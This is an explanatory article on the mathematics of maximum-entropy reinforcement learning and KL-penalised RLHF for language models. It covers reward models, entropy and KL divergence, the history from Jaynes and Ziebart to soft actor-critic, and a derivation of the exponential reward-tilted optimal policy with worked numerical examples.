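# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and reward-weighted regression for aligning language models

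## What do policy, reward, entropy and divergence mean for a language model?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more helpful, safer or more often correct. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a variant that also rewards randomness in the system's choices. Reward-weighted regression is supervised learning in which higher-scoring examples count for more. The mathematics linking the two methods needs only a few ideas from probability theory, each of which has a concrete meaning for a language model.

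### The model as a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability distribution over actions to every situation, or state. Lambert (2025) gives the example of a thermostat in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and, after many rounds of trial and error, learns to heat the room when it is cold.

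For a language model the situation is a prompt x, and the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces the response y to it. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another. The probability of a response is therefore a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8. After "Paris", it gives the end-of-sequence token, which stops the text, a probability of 0.5. The complete one-word answer then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

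The simplest way to fit text generation into reinforcement learning is to treat the whole response as one action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, does this. The model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a reward, and then the episode ends. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine, where each pull has one payout and doesn't affect the next.

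One can also treat each token as an action. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write this as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step choice. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action adds the next token to it. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the model produces the end-of-sequence token and receives a score for the whole response.

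The transitions in this process are deterministic because appending a token to a text can produce only one new text. In robotics, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and the learner has to explore to find out the transition probabilities. For text, these all equal one, so the probability of a trajectory is just π(y|x), and the token view and the whole-response (bandit) view assign a policy the same expected reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts the lack of dynamics to explore as the main appeal of the bandit view. When a model calls a search engine or runs code, it receives text it did not write, and *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) observes that the transitions then stay deterministic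 only if the tool adds no randomness of its own.

The token view lets us ask which parts of a response led to its reward. The value of a state is the expected reward from there on. The advantage of a token is the expected reward after choosing it, minus the value of the state in which it was chosen. A token that turns a promising proof into a wrong one has a negative advantage, even though the reward arrives hundreds of tokens later.

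### Where the reward comes from

The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores response y to prompt x. For most chatbot requests, nobody can write a formula for it, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

To turn comparisons into scores they used what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

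P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the comparisons.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. The scores are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some groups of contractors predicted a held-out group's choices with about 70% accuracy. A method that exponentiates the learned reward also exponentiates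 its errors.

For some tasks, a program can score the output instead, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against tests. The score can be as simple as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Practitioners call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Fan (2026) points out in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that the standard training objective has the same form either way, and only the source of r changes. Automatic checking removes the disagreement between human judges, but it can only score what people have found a way to check.

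### The usual order of training

The standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and took three steps. First, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it on demonstrations, which are good responses written by people, for about 13,000 prompts. Second, they trained a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. Third, the model generated responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the expected score, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT version. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest resulting model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time.

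Later recipes use recognisably the same components as those of 2022, but in more stages and in varying order. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, as training on roughly a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then briefly with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, went through a small supervised stage, large-scale reinforcement learning, supervised training on some 800,000 examples (many of them filtered outputs of the reinforcement-learning stage), and then more reinforcement learning.

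Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used in their last step, is one of two algorithms usually used for comparison. It samples responses from a recent version of the model, then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. It clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old probability to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to change that probability a lot in a single update.

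Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. Its loss falls when the preferred response's probability, relative to a frozen starting model, rises by more than the rejected response's.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) notes that standard RLHF fits the reward to whole responses but then optimises token by token, whereas the original derivation of DPO treats the response as a single action throughout. The paper also derives DPO at the token level, so this difference comes from the derivations and need not separate the methods in principle.

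### Entropy and divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a policy π and a prompt x it is

H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

with the sum running over all possible responses. Take a prompt with only three possible responses. If each has probability one third, the entropy is log 3, or about 1.10 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.80, and certainty gives 0. For a language model low entropy means that repeated sampling keeps producing much the same text. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, tracked it over a reinforcement-learning run and found that it fell from its level in the SFT model, which fits earlier reports that RLHF makes outputs less varied.

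The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q usually changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The average is taken over p, so a response to which p gives almost no probability has little effect on it, even if q gives that response a much higher probability.

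To see the asymmetry, suppose the target, the distribution we want the model to match, splits most of its probability evenly between responses A and B, while the model gives B almost no probability.

| Response | Target | Model | Contribution to KL(target ‖ model) | Contribution to KL(model ‖ target) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.45 | 0.89 | −0.307 | 0.607 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.01 | 1.713 | −0.038 |
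| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.406 | 0.569 |

The divergence is called the forward KL when the target comes first and the reverse KL when the model comes first. B accounts for nearly all of the forward KL but almost none of the reverse KL, because the model almost never produces it. If the model never produced B and gave A a probability of 0.90, the forward KL would be infinite, while the reverse KL would be only 0.62.

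The penalty in RLHF is a KL divergence with the trained model first. Write π_θ for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the frozen copy that it should stay near, usually the SFT model. The objective for a prompt x is then to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E denotes the average over responses y that π_θ itself produces. The temperature β sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. If the trained model gives some response four times the probability that the reference model does, the log-ratio is log 4, about 1.39, and at β = 0.1 that response loses 0.14 points of reward. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and so Ouyang and colleagues could charge the penalty one token at a time.

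Maximising this objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL from π_θ to the reward-tilted policy π*, which is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

### Supervised fine-tuning as forward KL

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward in it, yet it too minimises a KL divergence. Given prompts and responses (xᵢ, yᵢ), it adjusts the model to maximise Σ log π_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ), the log-probability that the model assigns to the responses in the data. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Let p be the distribution from which the responses came. With many examples, the average loss for a prompt approaches −Σ p(y|x) log π_θ(y|x), and adding and subtracting log p(y|x) inside the sum splits it in two:

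average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π_θ)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the data, so changing the model can lower the loss only by lowering the forward KL divergence, which takes the data distribution as its first argument. In the three-response example, if the target is the data distribution, its entropy is 0.949 and the forward KL is 1.406. Their sum is 2.355, which matches the average loss computed directly.

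The target here is whatever produced the data, including careless answers, and every example counts equally. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for sixteen passes through the demonstrations. The models began to overfit after one pass, with the loss on held-out examples getting worse, but further passes still improved both the reward-model score and human ratings.

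### Offline and online training

The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence matters in practice because estimating the divergence requires samples from the first. A fixed set of examples is enough for the forward KL in supervised fine-tuning, but the reverse KL averages over the model's own responses, which change with every update.

Offline training uses a fixed set of logged responses. The distribution that produced them is the data source, μ, which may be the reference model, an older model, another company's model or a group of people. Online training keeps sampling new responses from the model as it changes and scores each batch. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) presents the two as alternative ways to optimise the same penalised objective. PPO is an online method. DPO in its usual form is offline, but it can also be run on new preference pairs collected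 from the current model, and the preference pairs in the Tülu 3 recipe were of roughly this kind.

Offline training takes less computing time because a model has to write a new response token by token but can compute the probability of an existing one in a single parallel pass, which Han and Hu note is typically much faster. However, a fixed log contains no scores for responses that nobody sampled, including those that reflect new habits the model picks up during training. The distinction between online and offline training is also less sharp in practice than in the definitions. Large online systems generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and Han and Hu explain that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. When generation and training run at the same time, the samples may also come from a version of the model that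 is several updates old. Even nominally online training therefore often learns from a distribution slightly different from the model's own, and engineers correct for the difference by reweighting the samples.

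## What is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and where did it come from?

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a policy's entropy to the reward it is trained to maximise, so the best policy favours good actions without always taking the same one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy always takes the action that earns the most reward, even if another earns only slightly less.

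### The objective

Write sₜ for the state at step t and aₜ for the action taken there. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σₜ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ))]

where E averages over the trajectories that the policy produces. The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth.

Take a single state with two actions, one worth 1.0 and the other 0.8:

| Policy (better / worse action) | Expected reward | Entropy | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.05 |
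| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% / 0% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.996 | 0.098 | 1.045 | 1.001 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.920 | 0.673 | 1.257 | 0.954 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.900 | 0.693 | 1.247 | 0.935 |

At α = 0.5 the best policy is very close to the 60/40 split, and at α = 0.05 it is very close to 98/2. As α shrinks to zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a tutorial that much of the later literature uses, points out that dividing every reward by α would have the same effect as introducing the temperature, so only the size of the rewards relative to α matters.

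Entropy is the average of −log π, so a learner can maximise this objective by adding −α log π(a|s) to the reward at each step. An action the policy takes 1% of the time then gets a bonus of 4.6α, while one it takes 99% of the time gets 0.01α.

Entropy regularisation, an older and similar method, raises the policy's entropy at the states it visits, which stops the policy from becoming deterministic too early. Levine stresses that the objectives generally differ, because maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also counts the entropy of later steps. If two corridors offer equal rewards, a maximum-entropy robot is more likely to take the one that leads to more good exits.

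The objective is also closely related to the KL-penalised one used in RLHF. Entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) treats the entropy bonus as the special case of a KL penalty where the reference gives every action the same probability.

### Why reward randomness?

One reason to reward entropy is that it encourages exploration. A policy that settles on the first thing that works stops collecting evidence about the alternatives. Levine describes an experiment by Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) with a four-legged robot whose reward depended on its speed but not its direction. Standard reinforcement learning produces a policy that runs in one arbitrary direction, whereas the optimal maximum-entropy policy runs in all directions with equal probability. The maximum-entropy policy is the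 better starting point for later training the robot to run somewhere in particular.

Another benefit is robustness. A policy that has learned to score well despite its own random choices should cope better with other disturbances. Levine cites robotics experiments in which policies trained this way were very robust, but he wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet explored the theory in detail. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) also lists more stable training as a benefit, and reports that algorithms of this family often outperform their non-random counterparts.

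The third reason is to model human behavior. People do not act optimally, and a model that assumes they do will give zero probability to a driver missing a turn. If probability instead falls smoothly as reward falls, the model predicts that small mistakes are common and large ones rare. The researchers who brought maximum entropy into reinforcement learning wanted it for this purpose.

### From statistical physics to taxi routes

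The physicist E. T. Jaynes introduced the principle of maximum entropy in 1957. When the known facts fit many probability distributions, he proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, since any other choice would assume information that nobody has. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a commentary from SFI Press, explains that Jaynes used the principle to reinterpret statistical mechanics as a form of statistical inference.

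If all we know about a die is that its rolls average 4.5, rather than a fair die's 3.5, the maximum-entropy probabilities of rolling one to six are about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. Each extra spot multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 1.45. Maximising entropy with a fixed average always makes the probability an exponential function of the quantity being averaged. When that quantity is a reward, the probability is exponential in the reward.

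*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) made that replacement. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing. The paper described each driving route by 22 features, such as the miles it covers on each type of road and the number of left turns, and assumed that a route's reward is a weighted sum of these features. Under this assumption, if a model's routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes, they also have the same average reward, whatever the true weights are.

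The trouble is that many distributions over routes have the right averages, and many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that matched. When actions have certain results, it is

P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Equally good routes are equally likely, and a route that is better by one unit of reward is 2.7 times as likely.

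To fit the weights, their algorithm works backwards from the destination to compute the probability of each turn, then forwards from the origin to predict how often each road would be used. It raises the weight of any feature that real drivers use more than the model predicts, and repeats until predicted and actual use match.

The data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 held-out trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 77.7% for the best competing method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The model got at least 90% of the route right on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.8% for the best competing method. The improvement over that method is statistically significant but small. A clearer advantage is that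 the model gives a probability for every route, which some of the other methods could not do.

The paper also gives an example in which three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, the driver can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. If a model scores each turn by the best route still available, the two turns tie, so route 3 gets a probability of 50% and the other routes get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, because its value for a turn counts all the good routes beyond it. The same issue arises when a language model chooses its first token, since some openings leave many good ways to continue and others leave only one.

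### When information arrives over time

The road network was deterministic, so a driver who turned left always ended up on the road to the left. When actions have random results, the 2008 paper multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions, and assumed that the randomness had little effect on behaviour.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced this approximation. Their objection was that ordinary conditional entropy treats the whole sequence of states as known in advance, but a person choosing an action can't know what will happen afterwards. Causal entropy conditions each action only on what has happened so far:

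H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Maximising causal entropy while matching the observed features gives a policy that values each action by averaging over its possible results. This policy also provably has the lowest worst-case log-loss, which is higher the less probability a predictor gave to what happened.

They tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately flawed demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. An earlier method looked for a cost function that would make the demonstrations optimal, but none existed, and the resulting controller flew badly. The controller built from the maximum-causal-entropy cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), applied the same idea to pedestrians and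 to games with several players.

### The route through control theory

Control theorists had reached the exponential formula a few years earlier. Dymetman credits Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), who worked independently. In Todorov's version, the system has passive dynamics, which describe how it moves without control. The controller can change the next-state probabilities directly, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the passive ones.

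The attraction was computational. The value of a state normally depends on a maximum over actions, which makes the equations nonlinear. In Todorov's setting, let V(s) be the optimal value of state s and define z(s) = exp(V(s)). With a temperature of 1, the equations become

z(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

where p is the passive dynamics and the sum runs over possible next states. This is linear in z, so standard linear algebra can solve it, and researchers call such problems linearly solvable. Levine notes that the benefit is much less apparent in problems too large to store as a table of states. Kappen derived related results in continuous time, treating the system as a diffusion and averaging over its random paths.

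Passive dynamics play much the same role here as the reference model does in RLHF. Each defines a default behaviour, and a KL penalty discourages departures from it. This work is therefore mathematically closer to RLHF's objective than the plain entropy bonus is. The historical connection is weaker, since according to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results independently.

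### Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

Haarnoja and colleagues applied the objective to large neural networks in two methods, soft Q-learning (2017) and soft actor-critic (2018). Both build on Q-learning, in which a network Q(s, a) predicts the total reward that follows taking action a in state s. Standard Q-learning moves this prediction towards the reward just received plus the highest Q-value available in the next state. Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum with a smooth version, α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α), and takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α).

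This sum is easy to compute when there are only a few possible actions. But a robot's motor commands are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral that the learner has to estimate from samples. Levine explains that drawing an action from exp(Q/α) is then also difficult.

Soft actor-critic gets round this by training a separate policy network (the actor) that is easy to sample from, alongside networks that estimate values (the critic). In the general form that Levine gives, with the temperature written out, one round of learning goes as follows:

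1. The policy takes an action, and the learner records the state, action, reward and next state.
2. The learner moves Q(s, a) towards r + V(s′), where V is a second network that estimates the value of a state. If the reward is 1 and V(s′) is 2, the target is 3.
3. It samples a fresh action from the current policy at s and moves V(s) towards Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s). If the sampled action has a Q-value of 3 and a probability of 0.25, then at α = 0.5 the target is 3 + 0.69 = 3.69.
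4. It adjusts the policy at s to raise the average of Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s). This is the same as reducing the reverse KL from the policy to the distribution proportional to exp(Q/α).

Step 2 works regardless of why the action was taken, and step 3 samples a new action from the current policy, so the learner can reuse transitions that older versions of the policy collected. This matters a great deal when collecting each transition takes robot time. By 2020, Millidge and colleagues described soft actor-critic as simple, robust and state of the art among methods that learn without a model of their environment.

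### Control as inference

The same objective also falls out of a question about probability. Levine adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable Oₜ to each step, which is 1 if the step was "optimal", and defines its probability as

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)/α)

Probabilities can't exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting it from each of them ensures this. At α = 1, a step with reward 0 always counts as optimal, and a step with reward −1 counts as optimal 37% of the time.

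Now imagine choosing actions at random, many times over, and throwing away every trajectory in which any step failed. The probability that a trajectory survives is the product of its steps' probabilities, which is the exponential of its total reward divided by α. The survivors therefore follow the distribution

p(trajectory | all optimal) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp(total reward/α)

Finding a good policy becomes the problem of inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that everything went well. If the actions are first sampled from π_ref and α = β, the responses to a prompt, given that everything went well, follow the reward-tilted policy π*.

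Levine concedes that the definition of O looks arbitrary. He also shows that dropping O and multiplying each trajectory's probability by its exponentiated reward gives identical results. Treating control as conditioning on an observation is useful in practice because it lets us use the many approximate methods statisticians already have for such problems.

### Too much optimism

Conditioning on success goes wrong when the world is random. Suppose a driver can take a long road, which always gives a reward of −1, or a bridge. The bridge is open half the time, giving a reward of 0, and closed the other half, giving a reward of −10. The driver initially chooses between the two routes at random, and learns whether the bridge is open only on reaching it.

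At α = 1, the long road counts as a success 37% of the time. The bridge succeeds about 50% of the time, because it succeeds whenever it is open and almost never otherwise. So 58% of successful trips went by the bridge. A policy copied from those trips would send most drivers over the bridge, where the average reward is −5, even though the long road always gives −1.

This happens because the exponential turns rewards of −10 and −1,000 alike into near-certain failure, so the result depends almost entirely on the half of the outcomes that go well. Among the successful trips by bridge, the bridge was open to traffic more than 99.99% of the time. Levine describes the conditioned agent as assuming that it has some control over the world's randomness as well as over its own actions. That assumption is true by construction in Todorov's problems, but a driver has no control over whether the bridge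 is open.

Variational inference approximates a complicated distribution with the closest member of a simpler family, usually by minimising a reverse KL divergence. To stop the inference from altering the environment, Levine restricts the family to trajectory distributions with the true starting conditions and transition probabilities, so that only the policy can change. The transition terms then cancel out of the divergence. Once the remaining terms are multiplied by the temperature α, minimising the KL is the same as maximising J(π), the expected reward plus α times the entropy.

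For the driver, the value of the bridge becomes its true average, −5, and the policy takes the bridge 1.8% of the time. This procedure exactly matches the causal-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, who had derived it by asking what a decision-maker can know.

The two versions are equivalent for text. Token transitions are deterministic, so conditioning on success cannot make favourable transitions more likely, and the average over next states is the value of the single state that follows. Conditioning a language model on success therefore gives exactly the policy that maximises the entropy-regularised or KL-penalised objective.

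This holds only if the prompt is fixed and nothing else in the episode is random. If we conditioned on success across a pool of prompts, easy prompts would become more common among the successful episodes, which is the same optimism applied to the starting state. A search engine with changing results, a simulated user who replies differently each time, or a judge who gives the same answer different scores would bring back the bridge problem.

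## Why is the optimal policy an exponential of the reward?

For each prompt, exactly one policy gets the highest possible score on RLHF's KL-penalised objective, and we can write it down without training anything:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The reward-tilted policy is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

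The exponential appears because the KL penalty contains a logarithm. The penalty on a response y is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. If reward minus penalty were higher for one response than another, shifting a little probability to the better one would improve the objective. The shift would also raise the penalty on the better response and lower it on the other, but to first order these changes cancel in the average penalty. At the optimum, no such shift helps, so reward minus penalty has the same value c for every response. Solving for π gives π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − c)/β), and since the probabilities must add up to one, c = β log Z(x).

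### The proof

A short calculation confirms that no other policy does better. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives log π* = log π_ref + r/β − log Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL(π ‖ π*), for any policy π, gives

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

where E_π averages over the responses that π produces. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

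The left side is the objective. On the right, β log Z does not depend on π, so the policy affects only the last term. The divergence in that term is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so the maximum of the objective is β log Z, and only π* reaches it.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this identity for any reward that is bounded above, which ensures that Z is finite. The proof needs no calculus. Dymetman's note on exponential families derives the same optimum, and several other classical results, using only the fact that the KL divergence is non-negative. This fact follows from log t ≤ t − 1, because −KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) ≤ 0.

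The identity also shows that every other policy π scores below the optimum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*), which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lists as a standard fact. So if a neural network cannot represent π* exactly, maximising the objective means finding the network's closest approximation to π* in reverse KL.

Some researchers limit the divergence instead of penalizing it, and look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the solution has the same form, with β set so that the divergence equals Δ. It also shows that near-optimal policies must resemble π*, because if a policy satisfies the limit and its expected reward is within ε of the best, its KL divergence from π* is at most ε/β.

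### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. They sum to Z = 2.79, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | β log Z |
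| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 | – |
| π* at β = 4 | 0.412 | 0.317 | 0.271 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| π* at β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| π* at β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 1.97 | 1.47 | 1.60 |

At β = 1, keeping the reference policy would score 0.70 and always answering C would score 2 − log 5 = 0.39, both below the optimal policy's 1.03. Reward minus penalty is also the same for every response, as optimality requires. For A it is 0 − log(0.179/0.5) = 1.03, and the same calculation gives 1.03 for B and C.

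When β is very large, the policy stays close to the reference, and the best score, β log Z, approaches the reference's average reward, 0.7. As β shrinks to zero, the policy concentrates on C and the best score approaches the maximum reward, 2. Between these limits, the best score falls smoothly from the maximum to the average as the temperature β increases.

The formula also covers the entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference (with k responses, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log k − H(π)). The equal reference probabilities cancel, so π* is proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the temperature. In the three-response example, this gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 at α = 1. Response C has a higher probability than in the table because its reference probability is no longer low. For the earlier pair of actions worth 1.0 and 0.8, the exact optimum at α = 0.5 is to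 choose the first with probability 59.9% and the second with probability 40.1%.

### Rewards of 0 or 1

The formula becomes simpler for the 0/1 rewards that automatic checking often gives. Let q be the reference model's success rate on a prompt. Then Z = 1 − q + q exp(1/β), and the success rate of π* is

q exp(1/β) / (1 − q + q exp(1/β))

Put another way, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β).

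| Reference success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 35.5% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 45.1% | 85.8% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches this case by splitting the KL penalty into parts. One part penalizes changes in the success rate, and the others penalize changes in the proportions among the correct answers or among the wrong ones. Changing those proportions earns no reward, so the optimal policy keeps them fixed. The only unknown left is the new success rate z, and the objective becomes z minus β times the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with success probabilities z and q.

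The paper also solves the problem with the penalty reversed to β KL(π_ref ‖ π). The best success rate is then (1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq))/2. For a 10% reference rate, this gives 59% at β = 0.5, more than the 45% in the table, but only 91% at β = 0.1. With general rewards, the optimum under this penalty is βπ_ref/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential therefore depends on the direction of the KL penalty, and a different penalty would give a different function of the reward.

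As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model conditioned on success, which is the distribution we get by sampling from the reference and discarding every wrong answer. Dymetman calls it the filtered model and shows that it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any policy that is always correct. In one of Dymetman's examples, the reference gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong answers share the other 0.50. The filtered model gives the correct answers 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

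At β = 0, this distribution is not uniquely optimal. A policy that always gives the first correct answer earns the same expected reward, 1, as one that keeps all three in their reference proportions. With any positive β, the filtered model scores higher because its divergence from the reference is log 2 = 0.69, compared with log 10 = 2.30 for always giving the first answer. But the difference in score is only 1.61β, so at small β the objective only slightly favors keeping the variety.

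This matters when the model being trained can't represent π*. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the same five answers. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in almost the right proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Under the objective, the second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. Dymetman argues that lowering β in practice tends to push a limited model towards a few correct answers and away from the filtered model, and illustrates this with a toy experiment. This is a proposed explanation for the loss of variety that researchers see in large models, but the paper does not test it at that scale.

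Algorithms used in practice can also change the reward that enters the formula. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that DeepSeek used to train R1, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the gap between the rewards for right and wrong responses, which lets the policy move further from the reference at the same β. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that repeated GRPO updates take the success rate to a fixed point that is always higher than the reference's success rate and depends on both that rate and β.

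### What the formula leaves unchanged

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)

The optimal policy depends only on the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it, so rewards of 100, 101 and 102 would give the same policy as 0, 1 and 2. The arbitrary zero point of a learned reward model therefore doesn't affect the policy, even if it differs from one prompt to the next. The scale of the rewards does matter, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

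Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If the reference model is three times as likely to produce one as the other, so is π*, at every temperature. The KL-penalised objective preserves variety only in this sense. It doesn't spread probability evenly over good answers, and it retains any tendencies of the reference model that don't affect the reward.

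A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. If the reference makes one response a million times less likely than another, its reward must be higher by β log 1,000,000, or about 13.8β, for the two to be equally likely under π*. That gap is 13.8 points at β = 1, which is very large for a reward model whose scores differ by a few points, but only 1.4 points at β = 0.1.

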